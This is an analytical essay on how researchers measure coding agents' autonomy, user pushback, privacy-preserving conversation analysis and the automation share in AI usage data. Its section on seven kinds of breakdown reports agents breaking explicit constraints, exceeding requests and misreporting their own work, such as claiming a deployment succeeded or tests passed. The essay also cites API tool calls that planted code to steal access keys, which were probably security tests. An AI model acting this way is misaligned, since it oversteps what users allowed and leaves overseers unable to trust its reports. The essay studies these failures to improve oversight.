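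The mix of work also affects how often agents ask. SWE-chat's average includes many turns with little to clarify, such as saving changes to version control. Agents stopped to ask in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted new or restructured code, compared with 2.7% when the user wanted an explanation or tests. Anthropic's sample came from all interactive users and SWE-chat's from a few hundred open-source developers, so the people and projects also differ.

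I think the counting rule explains most of the gap, though nobody has tested this. SWE-chat's transcripts are public, so it would be fairly easy to count the turns that end with a question to the user, in any form, and compare that number with the interruptions in the same sessions. Until someone does, I wouldn't rely on either claim about whether agents or humans stop the work more often. Neither claim shows whether the agent asks at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions, and an agent that asked permission for everything would score very well on this measure.

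### Seven kinds of breakdown

A pushback rate does not show what went wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, by Tang and colleagues, tries to identify this using 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. The first SWE-chat release supplied 5,785 of the sessions. The other 14,789 come from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories from coding agents, and most of these took place in a code editor rather than a command-line tool.

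The researchers had GPT-5.4 read each whole session and extract episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done, with quotations as evidence. This produced 29,896 candidates, many of them wrong. Sometimes the model flagged behaviour based on its own assessment, although the developer had shown no dissatisfaction, and sometimes it blamed the agent based on files that were not in the log. A second pass checked every candidate against its quotations and kept 16,118. Two experts then reviewed 200 of those and judged 93% to be genuine. They also read 30 full sessions to look for missed episodes and gave the extraction an average of 1.77 out of 2 for coverage.

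An episode can belong to more than one of the seven forms, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Form | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint | 38.3% | marking tasks as done without the approval the developer required |
| Misreading what the developer wants | 27.0% | building an endless scroll when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | claiming that a deployment succeeded when it had not |
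| Faulty implementation | 17.8% | writing code that fails to compile |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6% | blaming a cache for a fault in one file |
| Exceeding the request | 10.2% | changing code when the developer asked for an explanation |
| Operational error | 2.9% | running a command with the wrong path |

The shop agent's work on the invoices would count as exceeding the request. Among such episodes where the log shows the resolution, the developer took over the work in 13.3%, a higher share than for any other form. The researchers suggest that clicking an undo button is easier than describing which changes to reverse.

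Only 9.3% of the episodes were visibly resolved. The other 90.7% have an unknown outcome and are not necessarily failures, since people who get what they wanted tend to move on without saying so. Of the resolved episodes, the agent fixed 91.5% after the developer pushed back, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. Tang and colleagues present this as evidence that safety depends on human oversight. But an episode enters the dataset only if a developer objected, so mistakes that an agent caught before anyone complained are mostly absent. The 91.5% figure is largely a result of that rule and cannot show how often agents correct themselves.

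In command-line sessions, Tang and colleagues found 0.051 breakdown episodes per user turn, about one in 20, while the first SWE-chat release had pushback in 41% of turns. Many of the sessions are the same, and the difference comes mostly from how Tang and colleagues count. They treat several corrections of one mistake as one episode, exclude changes of mind by the user, and threw out nearly half of the candidates on a second pass. Either rate could therefore be off by a factor of eight if quoted as "how often agents fail".

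Sessions in a code editor had more episodes per turn (0.132) than command-line sessions, so command-line agents, to which people tend to delegate larger jobs, seemed to need less correction. But when their mistakes caused damage, about 41% of it extended beyond the code or the immediate task, for instance to a live website, compared with 16% in editors. The two settings also differ in their agents and tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delegation.

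### Discarded code, undo and reverts

People can also reject an agent's work without a word, by not keeping it. SWE-chat measures this by replaying every file change the agent made, tagging each line by its origin, and comparing the result with what the developer committed. Baumann and colleagues calculate two rates:

- Coding efficiency is the number of agent-written lines that reach the commit divided by all the lines the agent ever wrote, including those it later replaced itself. It was 59.4%.
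- The code survival rate divides the same number by the lines that remained when the agent had finished. It was 65.4%.

If the shop agent writes 80 lines and then rewrites 20 of them, it has produced 100 lines, of which 80 remain. If the developer commits 60, the agent's efficiency is 60% (60 of 100) and its survival rate is 75% (60 of 80). Survival rate is the better measure of human intervention, because efficiency also falls when an agent revises its own drafts without human involvement.

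Humans deleted about 30% of the lines that agents wrote. In 92 of 100 deletions checked manually, the code did not reappear in the commit in any form, so most were real removals rather than moved code. A deletion doesn't always mean the agent did poor work, because developers often ask for throwaway scripts to track down faults.

The rates probably overstate how well agents perform. Abandoned sessions never enter the dataset, and if they accounted for a fifth of all agent-written lines, efficiency would drop from 59.4% to about 48%. Baumann and colleagues could also clearly match lines to commits in only 47.7% of sessions. Their breakdown by session type leaves out sessions in which the human wrote all the committed code. Some of those were only for questions, but in others the agent may have written code that the developer rejected entirely.

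Undo commands would give a more direct record. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that logs every file it creates, changes or deletes and lets the user reverse these operations with one command. The log covers only operations that go through the agent's own tools, so the system also takes a snapshot of the project at each step that changes files. From these records, a vendor could calculate what share of an agent's steps users reverse, and how soon. The paper says users rarely need to undo anything older than the last dozen or so operations, but it gives no rates, and vendors don't seem to publish them either.

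Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied Cursor's logs of whether tens of thousands of users accepted the agent's edits. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025), published on Cursor's blog, reports that developers accepted the agent's code about 6% more often, relative to the average, for each standard deviation of additional work experience. Junior developers, however, were more likely to accept suggestions from Tab, Cursor's autocomplete feature. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, an account of the study in the research newsletter RDEL, puts one standard deviation at 6.6 years and adds that the pattern held after controls for role, sector and seniority.

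This is a modest effect. If the average developer accepted half of the agent's edits, someone with 6.6 more years of experience would accept about 53%. Schulz suggests that experienced developers may give the agent better instructions, be more confident in judging its code, or give it better-defined tasks. Better instructions and tasks would improve the agent's work, while the second explanation is that the user is better at checking it. Both this study and Anthropic's find that more experienced people let the agent do more, but they don't confirm each other, because Schulz measured experience in years of work and Anthropic counted sessions with one product.

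Sarkar's study also followed the code after people had accepted it. When Cursor made its agent the default mode, merged pull requests rose by 39% relative to organisations that weren't using Cursor, and the share later reverted did not change significantly. Reverts are a useful check because they show that someone found a problem after the change had gone in. But the study covered only 24 organisations with Cursor and eight without, according to RDEL, so it could easily have missed a small increase in the revert rate. Even at an unchanged rate, 39% more merges means about 39% more reverts.

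### What a low intervention rate can mean

Setting aside changes of mind, how often a person intervenes depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, what share of them she notices, and what share of those she acts on. A developer who intervenes in 5% of turns may be correcting five out of six mistakes by an agent that errs in 6% of turns, or one in five mistakes by an agent that errs in 25%.

A low rate can also come from justified trust. A developer who has seen an agent rename variables correctly a hundred times can reasonably stop checking renames, and she may still read every change to the payment code. Unlike someone who has stopped paying attention, she looks harder when more is at stake. Vendors could test for this difference by comparing how long users take to answer permission requests, and whether they open the changed files, for low-risk and high-risk actions. Vendors probably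 already have these records or could easily collect them.

Telling good work from mistakes that users missed requires a measure of errors that doesn't depend on their complaints. Researchers at Meta came close to one in *Wink*. They built classifiers for the problems they found in sessions that engineers had marked with a "dislike" button, then ran them on a random sample of about 42,900 sessions, whether or not anyone had complained. About 29% contained at least one kind of misbehaviour, such as ignoring instructions, making changes nobody had asked for, getting stuck in a loop or repeatedly failing to use a tool. If interventions fell while this share held steady, the likely explanation would be that users were paying less attention. The measure is imperfect because agents can recover from some loops and failed tool calls without help, and because the classifiers were built from problems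 that users had noticed.

Defects found later are another independent check. Baumann and colleagues scanned each commit in SWE-chat for security flaws. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when human and agent both wrote code. Yet users kept more of the agent's code when vibe coding (65.0% against 55.9% of the lines it wrote) and pushed back about as often. Vibe coders seem to scrutinize the code less, objecting when a feature visibly fails but not reading the code behind it. The evidence is suggestive at best, since people may vibe-code different kinds of projects, and two of the scanner's rules produced 46% of all the flaws it found.

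False reports from the agent make this worse, because a user who relies on the agent's summary has no reason to step in when the agent reports that the tests passed. Tang and colleagues found misreporting in 22.6% of the episodes they collected, and the share grew over time. That figure includes only the false claims that developers caught. To estimate the rest, a vendor could have engineers review a random sample of turns in which nobody intervened and rerun the tests that the agent claimed had passed.

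## How private conversations are analysed without being read

The best evidence on how much people delegate to AI is in their private conversations with it. Telemetry can show that an agent took 40 actions, but only the conversation shows whether the user had planned those actions or left the agent to work out what to do. People also put medical problems, legal disputes and their employers' secrets into these conversations, and few would want staff at an AI company to read them. Staff could read only a tiny fraction anyway, since people sent about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025 (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025, *How People Use ChatGPT*).

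AI companies have a model read private conversations and give analysts only labels, counts and descriptions of large groups of conversations. Anthropic published its version, Clio, in 2024 and has used the same approach in its later studies of agents.

### One conversation through Clio

Suppose that Marta, who owns a bakery called Marta's Crumb, pastes an email from a Mr Hale into Claude's chat app. His wedding cake arrived two hours late. She asks for a reply offering a partial refund, then asks for a warmer tone, and copies the second draft. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe what would happen to this conversation if it fell into their sample:

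1. **Extraction.** Clio records some attributes directly, such as the number of turns. For others, a small model reads the conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user wanted overall. Its instructions forbid names, places and other proper nouns. For Marta, it might answer that the user wanted a reply to a customer's complaint about a late delivery.
2. **Grouping.** Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then chooses a set number of centre points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats. Marta's answer ends up near other replies to unhappy customers.
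3. **Naming.** A larger model receives 50 random answers from the group and the 50 closest answers outside it. It writes a short description and a name of at most ten words that distinguish the group from its neighbours, perhaps "Write replies to customer complaints".
4. **Dropping small groups.** Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Tamkin and colleagues do not give the minimums. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of output, uses fewer than 50 chats as an example of a group that Clio would remove.
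5. **Checking.** A further model rates each name and description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes groups whose text contains private information. "Reply to complaints about Marta's Crumb" would score 2, because it identifies a business.

Clio then sorts the remaining groups into broader ones. The analyst sees each group's name and size, and how other attributes, such as language, vary within it. Marta's conversation adds one to the size of its group. The process costs an estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations.

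To measure delegation, an analyst adds a question to the extraction step, such as whether the user handed over the whole task or worked on it with the model. Marta's conversation is hard to classify because she left all the writing to Claude but sent back the first draft. The model doing the extraction has to choose a label, and the analyst sees only the percentage of conversations that received each label.

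### How well the sorting works

Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole process on 19,476 artificial conversations that Claude had written on known topics in 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped the conversations without being given the topics, then assigned each group to one of 20 broad categories. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's reluctance to engage with these subjects explains some of the drop, partly because that reluctance made the test conversations worse.

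Staff also checked individual steps on real data, so a few people had to read conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Half of the summaries came from a random sample of conversations, and half from conversations that safety software had flagged. They judged 93% of the random half accurate, but with only 100 conversations the true rate could plausibly be from 86% to 97%. In a separate review of 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups, about 3% of the conversations in each group did not clearly belong there.

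Most of these tests concern topics, which are easier to recognise than delegation. In the test closest to rating autonomy, Claude and human reviewers scored the same 200 conversations for potential harm from 1 to 5. Their rankings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). A ranking can be right even if every score is too high, so this result supports comparisons between groups more than any single figure.

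The most common error in the summaries was leaving out part of what the user had asked for, which sometimes happened in long conversations on several topics. This is a concern for studies of agents because agent sessions are often long and move between tasks, so a method tested mainly on chats may do worse on them.

### How much private detail gets through

Tamkin and colleagues also ran their checking model at three points in the process, using a sample of 5,000 conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all of the group descriptions, which are what analysts see, scored 5, a few scored 4 and none scored lower.

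These results depend on the accuracy of the checking model. It was right on 98% of 1,237 test descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details the researchers had planted. But a model can miss a detail that another model from the same family also failed to remove, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards could fail together in this way. The results also show what leaks in ordinary use, so they are little evidence of whether someone could draw out another user's information by deliberately planting conversations.

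The protections apply to research. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final check, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts.

### OpenAI's pipeline

OpenAI's pipeline for ChatGPT uses categories that researchers chose in advance, whereas Clio finds its groups in the data. Chatterji and colleagues first run each sampled message through Privacy Filter, an internal tool that removes personal details. Models are then given the message and part of the conversation before it, and they label the message, for example by topic, by whether it concerns paid work, and by whether the user is asking for information, wanting something done or expressing a feeling. Researchers see only the labels.

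Fixed categories make it easier to compare months because the groups don't change with each run. But they hide uses nobody anticipated, which get counted under the nearest category or "other".

Chatterji and colleagues tested their prompts on public conversations. Their study sample excludes users who opted out of model training, users who said they were under 18, and deleted conversations. People with sensitive work may be more likely to opt out, so the sample probably underrepresents them.

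To compare use across jobs, the researchers matched some users to employment data in a "clean room", a secure environment that returns only aggregate results. The clean room ran only pre-approved queries and gave results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

Johnston and colleagues also use automated classifiers for Codex. One sorts users by the kind of work they do, and the researchers checked it against the job titles of OpenAI staff. It labelled over 90% of engineers as developers and over 90% of sales employees as general knowledge workers. This is a fairly easy test, since engineers and salespeople ask for very different things. Another classifier estimates how long a task would take a person. The researchers ran it only on a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose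 owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, so its results don't cover businesses.

### Formal guarantees

Neither pipeline offers a mathematical guarantee of privacy. A minimum group size can fail to protect someone when two queries cover nearly the same people. If one query returns a total for 100 users and another returns a total for the same 100 plus Marta, subtracting the first from the second reveals her value. Approving queries in advance makes this harder, but it relies on the reviewer noticing the overlap.

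Differential privacy limits how much a result can reveal about any one person. A procedure is differentially private if adding or removing any one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor, written e<sup>ε</sup>. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. For a count, the usual method is to add random noise. If each person contributes at most one conversation and ε is 1, the noise typically shifts the count by one or two, which is negligible for a group of 12,000 but matters for a group of five. If one person can contribute up to 100 conversations, the noise has to be 100 times larger to give the same protection.

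Text is harder to protect. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio's rich descriptions make formal privacy guarantees difficult to apply. One solution is to have a model tag each conversation with keywords from a fixed list, add noise to the keyword counts for each group, and have another model write the description from the noisy counts alone. The second model never sees a conversation, so it cannot leak more than the counts do. The grouping step needs similar protection. The description becomes vaguer, and Marta's group might be described as little more than "customer, complaint, refund".

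Most statistics on autonomy are counts or shares. In a sample of a million people with one conversation each, adding noise equivalent to one or two conversations would not visibly change the share who handed over the whole task. A company could therefore publish that share with a formal privacy guarantee and almost no loss of accuracy. It would lose detail only in the finer breakdowns and the text.

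### What a 90% accurate classifier reports

Privacy protection doesn't correct wrong labels. Suppose 10% of conversations are full delegation, and a classifier labels 90% of each kind correctly. Of every 100 conversations, it correctly labels nine of the 10 delegated ones and wrongly labels nine of the other 90 as delegated. The measured rate is therefore 18%, and half of the conversations counted as delegated are mislabelled.

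| True share of full delegation | Share the classifier reports |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% |

The error inflates the reported share of rare behaviour most. It also makes trends look smaller than they are. When the true share doubles from 10% to 20%, for example, the reported share rises by less than half.

Analysts can correct the share a classifier reports if they know its error rates. They subtract the false-alarm rate from the reported share, then divide by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. With a reported share of 18%, a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the corrected share is (18 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 10%. But the result is sensitive to errors in those rates. If the false-alarm rate is actually 15%, the reported share is 22.5%, and an analyst who assumes a 10% false-alarm rate gets a corrected share of 15.6% instead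 of the true 10%.

Error rates are hard to measure on private data because nobody can open the conversations to see which labels are wrong. Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code used telemetry as an independent check and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that its classifier labelled as creating or modifying code. Telemetry can only check labels for things it records. It doesn't record whether the user or the agent decided on a plan, so it can't verify the study's split of decisions between them. Anthropic also compared its classifiers with a stronger model, and they agreed on most sessions, but two models can make the same mistake.

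A classifier's errors can also run mostly in one direction. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls on its public API had some human involvement. When it checked the classifier by hand, the label "no human involved" was nearly always right, but the classifier sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none. One cause is that a transcript can contain a person's words without that person steering the agent, as when an agent moderates users' posts. Anthropic therefore treats its figures as upper bounds. For example, if the classifier mislabelled 30% of the calls that had no human involvement, the true share with human involvement would be about 61%.

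### Rare uses and outside checks

Minimum group sizes remove rare uses, which may include some of the most autonomous agents. Anthropic's February study excludes groups with too few tool calls or too few customers. If a single company ran an unusual agent around the clock with no supervision, its calls could fill a whole group and still not appear on the published map of risk and autonomy. The calls could also end up in a larger group of less autonomous uses, where the average would hide them. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

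Clio can sample whole conversations, which gives each one equal weight, or it can sample the model's replies and find the conversation each came from, which favours long conversations. If people delegate more in long conversations, the second method would show more delegation for the same month of use.

Outsiders cannot repeat these analyses on the original data, but they can test the method, because Anthropic and OpenAI have published many of their prompts. Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on two public collections of chats. The results were quite different from those for Claude, with many requests for image-generation prompts in one collection and many attempts to test the model's limits in the other. A public dataset therefore can't confirm a company's figures, but researchers could use one to measure the error rates of the company's classifiers. SWE-chat would suit this well, since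 Anthropic has already used some of its transcripts to illustrate its labels for expertise and success. A company could run its delegation classifier on a few hundred of those sessions and publish the results next to labels from human readers.

### Single requests to an API

When customers build agents on a company's API, the analyst doesn't have a whole conversation to classify. Each pass through the agent's loop reaches the provider as a separate request that repeats the history so far. If the shop developer's agent worked this way, its last turn would arrive as about 91 requests. Each would show one action and what came before it, so the analyst would have to join them to see one instruction followed by 91 actions. The developer's interruption might not appear at all, because the software would just stop sending requests.

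Anthropic cannot reliably link the separate requests that belong to one session. Grouping them by customer doesn't work, since one customer's software may serve thousands of people at once. Matching the history repeated across requests would probably work for simple agents, but not when the software shortens that history to save space, or when the main agent passes part of the job to a subagent that starts afresh. Customers could solve much of the problem by attaching a random session number to every request, though the provider would depend on them to do it consistently. A session number would also make it easier to follow one person's activity, and Anthropic wants the industry to develop ways of linking requests that preserve privacy.

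Even if Anthropic could link requests, it could not tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders is real or part of a test. An agent that seems to act alone may also pass its work to a person who reviews it before it takes effect.

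## Automation and augmentation in usage data

Anthropic uses classifiers of this kind for its Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude and how much of the work they hand over. The reports divide conversations into automation, in which the user gives Claude a task to complete, and augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on it together.

### Five patterns in two groups

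The September 2025 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) defines five patterns of interaction, two of which count as automation and three as augmentation. In the hypothetical examples below, Marta, the bakery owner, uses Claude for other jobs.

| Pattern | Group | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | automation | Claude completes a task with minimal back-and-forth | Marta asks for her allergen notice in French and copies the result |
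| Feedback loop | automation | Claude does the task and the user reports back as needed | she asks for a spreadsheet formula and pastes in each error message until it works |
| Task iteration | augmentation | user and Claude develop the work together | she drafts a menu with Claude, rewrites two descriptions herself and asks for a third to match |
| Learning | augmentation | the user asks for information or an explanation | she asks why her sourdough rises more slowly in winter |
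| Validation | augmentation | the user asks for feedback on her own work | she pastes in a letter to her landlord and asks whether it is clear |

Feedback loops and task iteration are hard to tell apart, even though feedback loops count as automation and task iteration as augmentation. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic illustrates a feedback loop with a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Marta sent back the reply to Mr Hale for a warmer tone, so it would count as automation too. But she was also revising a draft with Claude, and in the January edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) associate task iteration with words including "edit", "rewrite" and "revise".

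The choice matters because the two groups are close in size. In November 2025, augmentation led automation by 52% to 45%. If the classifier had labelled four percentage points of task iteration as feedback loops, automation would have led by 49% to 48%.

### The balance on Claude.ai

Each edition up to March 2026 compared a sample of conversations from Claude.ai, the chat product, with earlier samples. A few percent of conversations fit none of the five patterns, so the shares below don't add up to 100%.

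| Data from | Directive | All automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |
| February 2026 | – | 44% | 53% |

*Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition, describes the latest change as a slight increase in augmentation. The February percentages come from a summary of that edition, Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives the same figure for augmentation. The June edition does not continue the series in its main text. By then Anthropic had begun to combine chat with Cowork, its agent for non-coding work, so a new figure would not have been comparable anyway.

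Anthropic also changed the model that labels the conversations, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the previous edition to Sonnet 4. With Sonnet 4, automation was 49% of conversations in August 2025. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August data with Sonnet 3.7, automation came to 45%. If about 4% of conversations still fit no pattern, augmentation would have been around 51%, and automation would not have overtaken it. Directive use still rose significantly with the older model, but whether automation overtook augmentation probably depends on the classifier.

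The same problem affects the apparent reversal in November, because Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 for that month's data. Appel and colleagues call the effect of changing models modest, but the effect they measured in August was four points, as large as the whole fall in automation between August and November. The seven-point fall in directive conversations is harder to attribute to the change of model.

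Directive use can also rise without people deciding to trust Claude with more. Between the first two rows of the table, it rose by 12 points while automation as a whole rose by eight, so the share of feedback loops must have fallen by about four. If Marta's formula works the first time, she has no error to paste back, and a conversation that would have been a feedback loop becomes a directive one. In their September report, Appel and colleagues offered both better first attempts and growing confidence in delegating as possible explanations for the rise.

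One suggested explanation for the move back towards augmentation is new features that encourage collaboration, such as file creation and memory. Another likely cause is that some of the most automated work left Claude.ai. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that coding was moving from Claude.ai to Anthropic's API, where Claude Code had come to account for a large share of the traffic. If the people who delegate most switch to an agent, the remaining Claude.ai conversations will be more collaborative on average, even if people delegate more across all of Anthropic's products.

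According to Business Data Solutions, 38.1% of conversations were directive among people who had signed up within the previous six months, compared with 29.4% among everyone else. The overall share in February must lie between these two figures, so it was still below August's 39%. Similarly, after adjusting for the mix of tasks, Appel and colleagues found more delegation in countries that use Claude less.

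These findings seem to conflict with those from Claude Code, where experienced users auto-approve more. The chat data also counts against Anthropic's earlier suggestion that automated use might be more typical of experienced users. But auto-approval rates and chat transcripts capture different behaviour. A user can let an agent edit files without asking and still spend the next hour correcting it, which would look collaborative in a transcript. Both comparisons leave out people who stopped using the product.

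### Why the API looks more automated

In August 2025, 77% of the API traffic that Anthropic sampled was automation. In November about three-quarters still was, and 64% of requests were directive, twice the share on Claude.ai.

Much of the gap reflects how people use the API. For example, a shop's software might send Claude every incoming email to sort as an order, a complaint or spam. Nobody discusses the answers with Claude, and the shop would gain little from automating the sorting if somebody had to.

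But the gap is probably inflated because the classifier labels each API request separately. If Marta had written to Mr Hale through an app built on the API, her request for a draft and her request for a warmer tone would have been separate records. The first would look directive because the record ends before she asks for a change. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that some API records come from the middle of longer exchanges.

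Anthropic reports that automation in the API data then "decreased sharply" in February 2026, but the main text of its report gives neither a figure nor a cause. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. The growth of Claude Code would fit this explanation, because the classifier receives each coding job as many separate calls. A call from the middle of a job may contain a test result instead of a person's instruction, and it is not obvious which of the five patterns such a call belongs to.

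Automation on the API fell sharply, but Anthropic reports that augmentation rose only slightly. Automation, augmentation and unclassified requests must add up to 100%, so the unclassified share must have grown a lot, unless "slightly" is a loose description. The fall in automation is therefore poor evidence that businesses took work back from Claude. It also coincided with the growth of a product to which people delegate long jobs, and *Learning curves* describes coding as moving to "more automated workflows" on the API.

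### What the autonomy score adds

In January 2026, Anthropic began to score each conversation from 1 to 5 for how far the user delegates decisions to Claude. Appel and colleagues distinguish this measure of autonomy from automation with the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French. This is automation because Claude does the whole task, but Claude's autonomy is low because it has little to decide. Conversely, a user could spend 20 rounds building a website with Claude and leave the layout, colours and wording to it, and the conversation could count as augmentation with high autonomy.

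The automation share and the average autonomy score can disagree. API requests were twice as likely as chats to be directive in November 2025, yet Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average. In February 2026 the average autonomy score on Claude.ai rose from 3.38 to 3.41, according to Business Data Solutions, while automation fell by a percentage point. Newer and established users scored 3.42 and 3.40, although their rates of directive use differed by almost nine percentage points.

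Such small differences are also a weakness of the score. Software development and personal life management both averaged about 3.5 in November, although Claude estimated that the software tasks would take a person almost twice as long. With a million conversations, a change of 0.02 is statistically significant but too small to mean much in practice. Appel and colleagues mainly checked whether the new measures point in the right direction, and they warn against treating any of them as exact.

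The score is more informative when it compares products. For June 2026, Anthropic compared the same kinds of output from Claude Code and from chat and Cowork. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds, and by 0.37 points on average. About a third of the gap came from people making different things in Claude Code, such as apps, which leave more to Claude's judgement than translations do. The other two-thirds came from people delegating more when they made the same kinds of things. For blog posts and articles, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

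Claude Code sessions also use Anthropic's most capable models more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Sonnet. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. Some of the difference may come from users who opened Claude Code because they already meant to delegate the work. Perplexity's comparison matched the user and the request, so it gives better evidence of a product's own effect.

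### Risk and human involvement in API tool calls

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude rate the 998,481 API tool calls for risk as well as autonomy. Both ratings run from 1 to 10, so the autonomy scores can't be compared with those in the Economic Index. A risk of 1 means the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm.

Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Routine checks on whether a system was running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records for people who asked for them scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both. One that did was planting hidden code to steal access keys, which scored 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk, but Anthropic believes many of these calls were security tests.

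About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. 73% of the calls seemed to involve a human in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

The 73% figure is an upper bound on the human involvement visible in requests, because the classifier sometimes mistook text written by people for supervision. It does not count any review in a customer's other systems.

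The 0.8% of calls classed as irreversible offers limited reassurance, because the share of tasks that include one could be much higher. An agent that makes 49 lookups and then emails a customer in every task takes an irreversible action in 2% of its calls but in all of its tasks. Classification errors could also account for the whole 0.8%, if one reversible call in 125 were wrongly flagged. For safety, it would be more useful to know how many irreversible calls had no person involved. The sample would contain about 2,200 of them if people were involved in irreversible calls as often as in other calls.

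Human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more independence.

Classifier errors could account for some of this gap if simple tasks more often include people's words as material to process, but probably not all of it. If people were actually involved in 67% of calls for both kinds of task, Claude would have to wrongly detect a person in about 61% of the unattended simple calls and in none of the unattended complex ones. If people are in fact less involved in complex tasks, that is worrying, because those tasks are the hardest to check afterwards.

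### Who makes the decisions

Decision attribution divides a request into separate decisions, while the five patterns treat it as a single unit. Anthropic used this method to find that Claude Code users make about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions. When the shop's developer told her agent to stop the duplicate emails, the exchange was directive, so the whole task would count as automated. Under decision attribution, choosing what to fix would count as her decision, and choosing which file to change and how would count as the agent's.

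The averages give every session equal weight, whatever its length. Suppose a user makes both planning decisions in each of nine short sessions, and half of the 82 planning decisions in one long session. Her average share per session is 95%, but she made only 59 of the 100 decisions. If agents make a larger share of the decisions in long sessions, 70% overstates the share of all planning decisions that people make.

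Many decisions are shared, which makes them hard to attribute. If Claude proposes three approaches and recommends one, and the user answers "yes", either could get credit for the decision. This is probably common, since offering a choice between approaches was Claude's most frequent reason for stopping in the February study. Other decisions never come up in conversation. The shop agent did not ask whether moving the email to a new provider included rewriting the invoice templates. A classifier might count the agent's choice as execution because it was about which files to change, but for the developer it was about what the job was.

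### OpenAI's and Microsoft's categories

In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues labelled 49% of messages as asking (seeking information or advice), 40% as doing (wanting the model to produce something), and 11% as expressing.

The 40% does not measure ChatGPT's automation rate, because doing covers requests that Anthropic would divide between directive conversations, feedback loops and task iteration. A request for output counts as doing whether the user accepts the first draft or sends back ten. OpenAI counts messages, while Anthropic counts conversations. Marta's exchange about the wedding cake would add two messages to doing, and ten more revisions would add ten more, although each revision would make Anthropic's classifier more likely to label the conversation collaborative.

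*Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study, labeled 200,000 conversations with the Bing Copilot chatbot by the work activities the user was trying to carry out and, separately, by those the AI performed. If a user asks how to reset an oven's thermostat, the user's activity is repairing equipment and the AI's is instructing someone. If the user asks for a written reply to someone, both activities are writing. In 40% of the conversations, the two sets of labels had no activity in common.

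The split between automation and augmentation distinguishes AI doing a person's work from AI helping her do it, which a single label for the request can miss. It is less useful for measuring how independently the AI acts. The AI writes the letter to Mr Hale whether Marta dictates every point or lets it decide the size of the refund, and only a measure of who made the decisions would distinguish these cases.

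### Whether the person has left the loop

An automated conversation shows that someone asked for a result and got it without much discussion, but not what they did with it. Marta might go through the French allergen notice with a French-speaking colleague or print it unread, and the transcript would be classified as directive either way. Augmentation doesn't guarantee that she checked the notice either, since she could spend ten rounds on its tone and never look at the list of allergens.

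On the API, automation is better evidence that nobody is present, but far from conclusive. *Learning curves* highlights two kinds of automated work whose share of API traffic at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026: sales outreach, and trading and market operations. The trading group includes proposing investments and informing traders about market conditions, and a person may still read that output and decide whether to buy.

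Anthropic's own workforce shows how people can stay involved in agents' work without reviewing most of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. But the agents depended heavily on people, spending about 80% of session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, a press account of the study. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

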